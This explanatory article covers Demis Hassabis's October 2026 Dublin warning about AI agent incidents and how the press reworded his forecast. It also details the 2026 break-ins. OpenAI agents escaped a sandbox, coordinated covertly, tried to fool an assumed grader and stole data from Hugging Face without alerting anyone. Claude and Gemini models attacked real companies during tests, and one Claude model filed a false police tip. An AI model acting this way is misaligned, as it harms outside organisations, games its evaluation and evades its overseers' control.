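# Demis Hassabis's October 2026 warning of serious AI agent incidents within one to two years

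## Demis Hassabis, AI agents and the Dublin summit

On 14 October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, told a summit in Dublin that recent break-ins by AI agents were "early warning shots". He said serious incidents could follow within one or two years unless companies and governments did more to secure these systems.

A warning shot here is an incident that does limited harm but shows that a worse one is possible. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) quoted the phrase. ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar "incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026), a dispatch from the news agency AFP, reported the condition about companies and governments.

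### AI agents and sandboxes

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line (a text window for typing instructions to a computer). The model is often the same one used in a chatbot, but the software around it is different. In a plain chatbot, the model replies to a message and stops, and a person decides whether to act on the reply. In an agent, the software carries out the model's output as an instruction, for instance by opening a web page or running a command. It then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next instruction. This loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished, or until a person or a preset limit stops it.

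Suppose someone needs a train to a wedding in another city. A chatbot can suggest a route and explain how to book. An agent with access to the person's email, browser and bank card can find the time of the ceremony in the invitation, search the timetable, compare fares, fill in the passenger's details, pay, and add the journey to the calendar. If the booking site rejects the card, the agent may try a second card saved in the browser or open an account with another seller. Users mostly want this persistence, since an agent that gave up at every obstacle would save them little work. But it can also lead an agent to do something its user would have forbidden if asked.

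An AI agent can cause harm directly by taking a wrong action, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it. The damage an agent can do depends a good deal on what it can access, and less than one might expect on how capable the model is. A mediocre agent with an administrator's password can do more damage than a brilliant one that can only read public web pages.

Developers therefore want to know what an agent can do before they give it access to real systems, and hacking is among the skills they most want to measure. They test the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no access to outside systems. For a hacking test, they might build an imitation company network, fill it with invented staff records, plant some weaknesses and instruct the agent to get in. If the sandbox works, the agent can break in without harming anyone.

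A sandbox can fail in two ways. The people who set it up may accidentally leave it connected to the internet, so that the agent attacks a real company while following an instruction meant for an imaginary one. Or the agent may find a weakness in the sandbox and use it to get out. Careful engineers can do a lot to prevent accidental connections. Escapes are harder to rule out, because the hacking skills being tested are the same ones an agent would need to escape, and stronger models need stronger sandboxes.

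### Misuse and loss of control

AI agents can cause harm through misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as a criminal who instructs an agent to break into a hospital's network and copy patient files. Loss of control means that an AI system does harm that no person asked it to do. For example, a hospital technician might tell an agent to speed up a slow database, and the agent might break into another department's server to use its spare capacity. This is loss of control even if the technician notices within minutes and shuts the agent down, because the term covers small and reversible cases as well as catastrophic ones.

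The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) mentioned an odd loss-of-control incident from that year as background to the Dublin speech. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had discovered that one of its models had submitted a false tip about a homicide to the police.

Some cases are harder to classify. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make a stranger's agent send the attacker the stranger's passwords when it reads the page. This is misuse because the attacker asked for the harm, even though the agent's user did not. A vague order such as "get this done whatever it takes" is more difficult. The user asked for persistence, but if the agent breaks into a system to finish the task, whether anyone "asked for" the harm depends on how literally one takes the order.

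Misuse and loss of control can look identical to the victim, because an intruder in a network leaves much the same traces whether or not a person directed it. But the remedies only partly overlap. Against misuse, a company can check who its customers are, train its models to refuse harmful requests and cut off accounts that abuse them. These measures don't help much when an honest customer makes a harmless request. The main tools against loss of control are sandboxes, tight limits on what an agent is allowed to access, and monitoring that can halt it partway through a task. A call to "secure" AI agents could mean either set of measures, and a company that does well on one might do badly on the other.

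### Hassabis and his change of role

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought the company in 2014, as Gizmodo recounted. In 2023 Google merged it with its own research team, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and its parent company Alphabet, jointly announced the merger and, in *Google DeepMind*, presented it as a way to make faster progress and develop more capable systems more safely. Hassabis also leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with John Jumper and David Baker, as 杨 (2026) noted in *DeepMind 重组*. Hassabis and Jumper won their share for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

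Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of the laboratory on 5 August 2026, ten weeks before the Dublin speech. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, in which Google published the messages he and Pichai sent to staff that day, announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would keep Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as its senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and nobody took the title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for frontier research, the Gemini app and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

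Hassabis told staff in a note that he was making the move because artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human, now felt close, and he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". He planned to work with Pichai on strategic and global questions about AGI, advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders of the laboratory, and put more effort into Isomorphic. He wrote that people had to get the next steps right for humanity's sake, but he did not mention agents or their security. Within ten days he was using the move to press for independent oversight of the most powerful AI models, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026), which reported that he had discussed the proposal with the leaders of other laboratories.

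Journalists described the reshuffle less warmly. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported it alongside delayed models and a string of prominent departures. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, announced the same day that he was leaving to start a company. A Google spokesperson told reporters that the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Employees who spoke to Fortune (2026) saw power moving back from London-based DeepMind to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

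Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. Hassabis's own note lends this some support, since he wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". If Peers is right, the August change affected Hassabis's title and schedule more than his influence over what Google builds. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far he chose the move and how far Google's troubles prompted it.

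His current position matters more for judging his forecast than the exact reason for the move. He still advises on Google's models and research, so he probably knows more than the public does about what the next agents can do. He is also a senior figure at a company that sells them, so he has an interest in how governments respond to the risks. But he no longer directs the laboratory's daily work. When he said in Dublin that companies had to do more about security, that included his own, where Kavukcuoglu was in charge of building the models.

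Press reports of the speech gave Hassabis different titles. The News International called him DeepMind's "chief" in its headline but correctly called him "co-founder and chair" in its first sentence. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) also used the correct title. Another report called him the laboratory's former head, which is fair because he is no longer chief executive, but could lead a reader to think that he had left.

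### The International AI Summit

Hassabis gave his warning at the International AI Summit, a one-day event in October at the RDS, the Royal Dublin Society's venue in Ballsbridge, Dublin. The Irish government convened it as a flagship event of Ireland's presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws. Ireland holds the rotating six-month presidency from 1 July to 31 December 2026, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, which organised the summit. EU leaders held a separate AI summit in Dublin in November, which Stanciuc (2026) covered in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*.

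The summit focused more on competitiveness than on safety. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *International AI Summit* gives the theme as "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness" and lists three strands: applied AI in particular industries, infrastructure, and "The AI Opportunity Ahead". The event's website, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *International AI Summit*, placed AI agents in the third strand, as one of the frontier developments that the summit would showcase. Trustworthy governance was also included there, but as a competitive advantage. Attendance was by invitation only. In September the site listed three Irish politicians, two members of the European Commission and 22 company executives as speakers, but not yet Hassabis.

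Liz Carolan, a fellow at the policy publication Tech Policy Press, attended the summit. In *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash*, Carolan (2026) wrote that industry executives dominated the agenda, while protesters outside objected to the lack of independent or critical voices. The organisers had added one trade union representative in the weeks before the event, after Irish lawmakers complained that workers had no representation. Several attendees told Carolan they saw the summit as mostly an exercise in national branding. The government had set aside €341,000 for it from the presidency budget, and two other state agencies contributed undisclosed sums.

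Even so, more than one speaker raised the year's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermined trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called 2026 "sobering" and argued for safety brakes on AI and for new laws, as The News International reported. Hassabis also said that governments should balance regulating AI against seizing its opportunities, a message that suited the hosts better than his warning. He was therefore not alone in his concerns, but the summit had no power to impose the security measures he wanted.

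The summit produced the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence, which Niamh Smyth, Ireland's minister of state for AI, signed for the host country. Kitson (2026), in *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence*, reported that the signatories pledged to "reduce critical dependencies" and to help European organisations keep control of their data and AI capabilities. Kitson also complained that the text never defines sovereignty, and pointed out that Italy and Spain were missing from the signature pages.

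## What Hassabis said in Dublin and how the press dated it

The evidence for the wording of the warning comes from news agency reports, mainly by Reuters and AFP, and from articles that reprinted or translated them. A full recording or transcript would be better evidence than any of these. The agencies agree on most of the substance but differ on when serious incidents might come, and newspapers widened that difference in their headlines.

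### The quotation

The News International printed the longest English quotation. In it, Hassabis called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots for us" and said that "systems aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major". He said that incidents "could be (major) looking into next year and the next couple years". The condition he attached was that "we don't do more work" to secure the systems, and his "we" covered governments, single companies and the industry as a whole.

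The newspaper credited no agency for these words, but Internetua's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак* (2026), a Ukrainian article, and 蕃新聞's *Google DeepMind執行長警告 AI 駭客攻擊是「早期警訊」籲速推國際監管* (2026), on a Taiwanese news site, both attributed the same remarks to Reuters. The quotation therefore almost certainly came from Reuters. It is slightly ungrammatical, and taken literally it has Hassabis warning people that AI systems are weak. This is a reason to trust it, since a reporter who was paraphrasing would probably have fixed the sentence, as Internetua's translator did by adding a colon.

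The reporter added two things in brackets. One is the word "major", which is a safe addition. Hassabis had just said that the incidents "aren't that major", and English speakers often drop an adjective they have just used, as in *they aren't, but they could be*. The Italian agency askanews, whose dispatch appeared in Zazoom's *Hassabis di Google* (2026), used a pronoun in place of the adjective ("potrebbero diventarlo", "they could become so").

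The other insertion, "(hacking incidents)", explains what Hassabis meant by "these", but AFP explained it differently. It wrote that he was talking about cases in which people had lost control of autonomous agents, according to the Spanish text in *Líder de Google DeepMind advierte que agentes de IA podrían provocar incidentes*, published by La Nación in Costa Rica. The two descriptions only partly overlap. A false tip to the police is a loss of control but not a hack, whereas a criminal who sends an agent into a bank's network commits a hack without losing control of the agent. 刘 (2026), in *谷歌首席科学家警告*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quoted Hassabis as saying that AI agents had launched hacking attacks this year and that these were early warning signals, which supports Reuters's description. An agent that breaks into a system without being told to fits both agencies' descriptions,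 so such an incident falls most clearly within the warning.

AFP also quoted a small hedge that is missing from the English, with Hassabis calling the incidents "en cierto modo, señales de alerta" ("in a way, warning signs"). Hassabis may have said "sort of" and Reuters left it out, or AFP may have quoted a different moment. The two agencies probably covered the same appearance, because their stories came out close together. Jornal de Brasília's *IA pode provocar 'incidentes graves' em um ou dois anos* (2026), which has AFP's wording in Portuguese, went online at 11:22 Dublin time, and The News International's article followed at 12:48.

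"Warning shots" is certainly Hassabis's own phrase, because he had been using it for months. In May he called Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, "a good warning shot across the bow", as Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported. In July he applied it to AI-driven cyber risks in general, in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### "Major" or "serious"

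Many newspapers put "serious incidents" in quotation marks ("incidentes graves" in both Spanish and Portuguese), but "serious" is more likely AFP's translation of "major" than Hassabis's own word. In the AFP text that La Nación printed, Hassabis considers that the incidents so far "no han sido graves" ("have not been serious"). The English quotation has "aren't that major", so AFP seems to have used "grave" for "major" throughout. The askanews translator made the same choice, writing "non sono così gravi".

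Other translators kept closer to the idea of size. 刘 used 重大, the ordinary Chinese word for "major". The Serbian broadcaster RTV wrote "veće incidente" ("bigger incidents") in *Laboratorija za istraživanje VI* (2026). The Belgrade daily Politika had much the same text but used "ozbiljni" ("serious") in the headline of *„Gugl” upozorava* (2026).

Hassabis may also have said "serious incidents" at some point in the session, and AFP's quotation marks are some evidence that he did. But the only English sentence on record has "major", which differs slightly in meaning. If an agent copied a few files from each of ten thousand companies, most people would call the incident major, though the harm to each company might be slight. A patient's death after an agent disabled one hospital's equipment would be serious, even though it happened in a single building. "Serious incident" is an acceptable label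 for the event in the forecast, provided that nobody derives a definition from the adjective.

AFP's translation also obscured a comparison in the English. Hassabis said that the incidents so far weren't *that* major, and that later ones could be. He meant something worse than the break-ins of 2026, but he didn't say how much worse.

### Four claims

The quotation combines four claims, and each of them needs different evidence.

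Hassabis was interpreting events that had already happened when he called the hacks early warnings. By calling them "early", he implied that he expected more. This claim alone would be hard to disprove, because a warning can be genuine even if people heed it and nothing worse follows.

The claim that the hacks did little harm because the systems are still weak is probably the most disputable of the four. If it is right, the danger grows with every stronger model, even if companies give their agents no more access. The News International explained in its second report that the same weaknesses have bigger consequences as systems get stronger. But the agents may instead have reached places where little could go wrong, or people may have caught them in time. In that case the models of 2026 could already have caused a major incident, and the date of the first one depends heavily on how much access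 companies give them. 刘's account of the speech is consistent with both explanations. It reports Hassabis saying that AI had entered an era of agents over the past year, and that the ability to act by itself makes a system both more useful in the real world and riskier.

Hassabis said incidents could become major in the next year or couple of years, but he gave no probability. "Could" might mean a chance of one in fifty or one in two, so his forecast will not be false if 2028 ends without a major incident. He will deserve some credit if one happens, but how much depends on how likely other people thought it was. He presumably had more than a remote chance in mind, since he was using the warning to argue for new safety rules and an international standards body.

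Hassabis's warning applies if people do not do more to secure the systems, a condition that news outlets worded differently. Reuters quoted him as saying "we" must fail to do *more* work, while AFP paraphrased the condition as companies and governments failing to take *appropriate* measures. The Italian agency ANSA wrote of "adequate" measures, and RTV of doing "what is necessary".

The difference in wording could decide whether the forecast comes true. Suppose every large AI company doubles its security staff in 2027, but an agent still shuts down a port for a week in 2028. Under Reuters' wording, the companies did do more, so the condition was not met and the forecast didn't apply. Under AFP's wording, the closed port shows that the measures were not appropriate, so the condition was met and Hassabis was right. AFP's version is a flawed test because any major incident can serve as proof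 that the measures were inadequate. Reuters' version at least lets an observer compare security work before and after October 2026, although Hassabis gave no indication of how much more would be enough.

Hassabis said that a major incident could happen without more work. He did not promise that more work would prevent one, although most listeners will hear the sentence as "unless we do more", which suggests that doing more would be enough.

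Hassabis's "we" included his own industry and, by implication, Google. AFP replaced it with "companies and governments", which makes him sound more like an outside critic. 蕃新聞 placed the duty on the industry alone in its opening sentence and mentioned governments in a later paragraph.

### How newspapers dated the warning

The sentence that headline writers had to compress into perhaps a dozen words contained a time range, a "could" and an "if". Of 20 headlines on the speech, in eight languages, 12 gave some indication of time, but none of those 12 kept both the "could" and the "if".

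The headlines in ABC Color, La Nación, Jornal de Brasília, CR Hoy (*Presidente de Google DeepMind*, 2026) and Gestión (*La IA podría causar “incidentes graves” en uno o dos años*, 2026) used AFP's "one or two years". All five kept "could" but dropped the condition, though ABC Color, CR Hoy, Gestión and La Nación included it in their opening sentence or summary.

Another five headlines mentioned only two years. Three were in RTV, Politika and Peru's Correo (*Google DeepMind advierte que agentes de IA podrían causar incidentes graves*, 2026). The other two, from the Italian agencies ANSA and askanews, had no main verb, so they lost the "could" but kept the condition, the reverse of what AFP's clients did. Translated literally, ANSA's reads roughly "from AI systems serious incidents within two years without security measures", and askanews' "serious incidents in 2 years if we don't act".

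Internetua's headline was about the threat of large-scale cyberattacks "as early as next year". The headline in the Argentine daily Página 12, *Alertan que la IA podría generar “incidentes graves” en poco tiempo más* (2026), gives no number, only the phrase "en poco tiempo más" ("before long").

The remaining eight headlines had no date. The Irish Times, the local paper of record, ran two stories with no date in either headline. In Uruguay, El País led with the warning signs in *"Señales de alerta": jerarca de Google lanza una advertencia* (Zeballos Báez, 2026). The Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda left the date out of its headline, *مدیران گوگل و مایکروسافت هم درباره خطرات فزاینده هوش مصنوعی هشدار دادند*, but said in the summary that far more serious incidents were possible from next year.

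The table compares the main versions. It counts the two-year periods from the day of the speech.

| Version | Wording on the date, translated where necessary | Latest date implied | Condition in the headline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters' quotation, in The News International | "next year and the next couple years" (text) | 31 December 2028 | No |
| AFP, in ABC Color | "in one or two years" (headline) | 14 October 2028 | No |
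| ANSA, in Zazoom | "within two years" (headline) | 14 October 2028 | Yes |
| askanews, in Zazoom | "in 2 years" (headline) | about 14 October 2028 | Yes |
| Correo | "in two years" (headline); "in one or two years" (summary) | 14 October 2028 | No |
| RTV, in *Laboratorija za istraživanje VI* | "in the next two years" (headline) | 14 October 2028 | No |
| Internetua | "as early as next year" (headline); "next year or in the next few years" (text) | 31 December 2027 by the headline; none by the text | No |
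| 蕃新聞 | "within the next one to two years" (opening); "next year or the coming years" (later) | 14 October 2028 by the opening; none by the later text | No |
| 刘 | "next year or the coming years" (text) | None | No |
| Página 12 | "before long" (headline) | None | No |
| رادیو فردا | "from next year" (summary) | None | No |

### From a range to a deadline

Most of the two-year headlines probably began with AFP's "one or two years". An editor short of space keeps one number from a range, and the higher one is the cautious choice. Correo's page, for example, has two years in the headline and one or two in the summary. Without the lower number, "two years" reads like a deadline, although Hassabis had described a period in which something might happen at any time. The Italian "fra 2 anni" is more specific still. It normally means "two years from now", so a literal-minded reader would expect trouble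 around October 2028 and none before.

Internetua kept only the near end of the range, writing "as early as next year". Its headline was also about cyberattacks carried out "with the help of AI", which sounds like misuse, whereas Hassabis had mostly been discussing incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked them to do. The idea of large-scale cyberattacks may have come from the end of the same article, which summarised an Axios report about technology executives preparing for a disaster of that kind.

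The step from possibility to prediction is clearest on La Nación's page, because the newspaper told the story several times there. The headline and AFP's text have "podrían provocar" ("could cause"), while the caption under the main photograph has "causaría" ("would cause") and a flat two years. The summary that La Nación supplied to search engines also moved the condition, so that the serious incidents come in two years "si se pierde el control" ("if control is lost"). That is close to a tautology, because the warning was in large part about losing control of agents.

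Some outlets put these changes in quotation marks, which made them look like Hassabis's own words. In its Spanish text, AFP quotes only two words of the opening sentence, "incidentes graves", and paraphrases the rest. RTV's story, credited to the French newspaper Le Figaro, presents nearly the same sentence entirely as a direct quote from Hassabis, including the one-to-two-year window. The paraphrase probably passed through French into Serbian and gained the quotation marks along the way. The Italian site Quotidiano put askanews' headline in quotation marks, as if Hassabis had said it. Internetua quoted him as warning that the situation could "quickly" change and become "critical", but neither word is in the English.

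Some newspapers also attributed the warning to Google DeepMind rather than to Hassabis. Correo and ABC Color did so in their headlines, and Politika opened by reporting that the laboratory had announced that bigger incidents might happen in the next two years. Nothing in the reports suggests that Google issued any such statement. Hassabis no longer ran the laboratory day to day, and a reader who takes his remark for a company forecast will give it too much weight.

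None of this was unusual or dishonest. Most of the articles include a fair version of the warning in the text. But someone who looks back in 2028 will probably find the headlines first, and may conclude that Hassabis unconditionally predicted serious incidents by October of that year.

### The forecast window

The forecast window is the period in which the event has to happen for the forecast to come true. The published versions support several.

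"Next year" alone, as in Internetua's headline, means the calendar year 2027, which ends on 31 December 2027. AFP's "one or two years", counted from the speech, ends on 14 October 2027 or 14 October 2028. The quotation itself is harder to convert into dates. Because "next year" is a calendar expression, "the next couple years" most naturally means the calendar years 2027 and 2028, so the window closes on 31 December 2028. A listener could also add the two phrases together, one year and then a couple more, and arrive at the end of 2029. If "couple" loosely means "a few", as the Chinese and Ukrainian translators took it, the window has no closing date.

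If, for illustration, the chance of a major incident is a constant 20% in any twelve months, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − 0.8^*t*. That is about 24% by the end of 2027, 36% by 14 October 2028, 39% by the end of 2028 and 51% by the end of 2029. On these figures, it makes little difference whether the window closes in October or December 2028, but moving the end a year earlier or later changes the odds a good deal.

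The most defensible window runs from 14 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. It is based on the quotation, which is closer to Hassabis's own words than any paraphrase, and it takes "couple" in its ordinary sense of two, as AFP and askanews both did when they reported from Dublin. It also covers every version that has a definite end, so nobody can later call the forecast a failure by picking the strictest headline. The window ends 78 days later than AFP's version, which slightly favours Hassabis. If the first major incident falls in those 78 days, it would be fair to say that it fell within the quotation's timeframe but after the end of AFP's.

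The case for 2029 is weaker, though not absurd. People who say "next year and the next couple years" are usually extending the period as they speak, and they tend to count next year as one of the couple. AFP's "one or two years" suggests its reporter understood him this way. A recording might still change this reading, for instance if Hassabis gave a clearer date elsewhere in the session.

It is more sensible to start the window on the day of the speech than on 1 January 2027, the start date on a strict reading of "next year". The strict reading would exclude an incident in December 2026, but nobody would treat a disaster two months after the speech as evidence against Hassabis's warning. AFP's version also plainly includes the remaining months of 2026.

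The end of 2027 is a useful date for an interim check because Hassabis explicitly named next year, so he must have thought a major incident possible by then. If 2027 passes without one, the forecast will look somewhat less likely to come true, though it will not have failed.

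## The 2026 agent break-ins behind the warning

By the time Hassabis spoke in Dublin, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each confirmed that their AI agents had entered another organisation's computers without permission. The earliest break-in happened in January 2026 and the largest in July. Most began in tests in which a company told an agent to hack an imaginary or specially prepared target and the agent went on to hack a real one.

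### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and were inside its systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". About 95% of the attackers ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

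Two reports from August reconstruct the attack, one by OpenAI and one by three outside researchers. The three, two staff members of METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traced the attack to tasks the agents could not complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

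OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of those stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. However, they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated grader would read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, and broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and as Wijk and colleagues point out, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

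The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories, took passwords and keys, and copied some private datasets, putting parts of them in public storage. They also changed a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data and called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization".

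The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." A search of about 1,300 records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

OpenAI's report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers, whereas Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the search for the grader. In their sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly looking for information about the grader and about 30% for solutions or other agents' records. These percentages are rough, because the agents were sorted by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which did not cover the company's safeguards or whether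 the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected them probing the research network, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed an internal service, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down and closed the gap, and testing resumed two days later. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another.

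Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced a security incident three days later. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert revealed a separate intrusion in which agents had gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. The resulting investigation connected OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) criticised the week-long gap and warned that a similar failure could one day involve a bank or a hospital.

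On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

### The Australian Medicare portal

Agents were reaching public bodies as well as technology companies. In June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

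The incident was one of many. By 16 October, two days after the Dublin speech, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

### Anthropic's four break-ins and the false tip

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three break-ins by its Claude models, the earliest from April. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, the company found a fourth, from January, which it disclosed in September. In all four cases Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by the security firm Irregular, in which it had to break into an imaginary organisation's computer and retrieve hidden information. The instructions told Claude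 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 probably did the most harm. The fictional company in its exercise shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It also deleted records. In each run, its reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the model carried on.

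Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that machine to get into the company's database.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that the company was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its exercise.

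Anthropic found the first three cases within two days of starting to look and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Its first search missed the January case, so that case went undetected for about seven months.

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it blamed the faulty test setup more than the models, saying that Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. But in its September assessment, Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on the beliefs Claude stated in its reasoning. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model largely kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the break-ins to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted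 evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. METR agreed to investigate all four cases independently.

Not every such case involved an open connection that nobody knew about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

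Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted the false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, five days before Hassabis spoke, along with other unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*.

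### Google and Meta

Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies in May during a security test run by Irregular. Hassabis was still chief executive of the laboratory that built the models. Irregular had designed the test around an imaginary company, but through human error the company's name matched a real internet domain, and some of the test environments accidentally had internet access. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal's findings, reports that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system in one run and used login details left exposed online in the other two.

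The newspaper was the first to report the break-ins, which Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, confirmed on 18 September. She said that Gemini had mistaken the websites for part of the authorised test, and that Google had made sure the three companies knew. According to Google, Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and it caused no damage. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, added that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. By these accounts, Google's incident did less harm than OpenAI's or the worst of Anthropic's.

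The public did not learn of the break-ins until about four months after they happened, a delay that TechSpot put in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their own cases in July. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that, until September, Google was one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a security lapse. Hassabis gave his warning in Dublin 26 days after Google's confirmation.

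Google also said it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. This may be right, but Anthropic said something similar in July about exercises from the same supplier, and withdrew it six weeks later after a closer study. The matching name explains why Gemini might have attacked one real company, but less clearly why it used exposed login details to enter two others. Even the fact that Gemini stopped is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, but it continued its attack in most of the company's reruns of that episode.

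Of the four companies' cases, Meta's is the least documented. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed the incident (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

### What the incidents have in common

Several of the agents attacked real systems after running into an obstacle. The ExploitGym agents had impossible tasks, and two of the Claude models had trouble reaching their imaginary targets. In the website cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task. The company's experimental model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents.

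OpenAI and Anthropic had also turned off some of their usual safeguards for the hacking tests to measure what the models could do. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product cut attempts to break into outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, and showing that a safeguard stops an attack they have already studied is easier than showing that it stops a new one. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that agents in ordinary use break into companies at anything like the rate seen in the tests.

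There were fewer separate failures than the number of incidents suggests. All four of Anthropic's break-ins and all three of Google's happened in Irregular's exercises, where different models had similar instructions and the same kind of accidental internet access. The Hugging Face break-in was different because OpenAI's agents found their own way out of the sandbox. Hundreds of them also worked together, while each Claude model acted alone.

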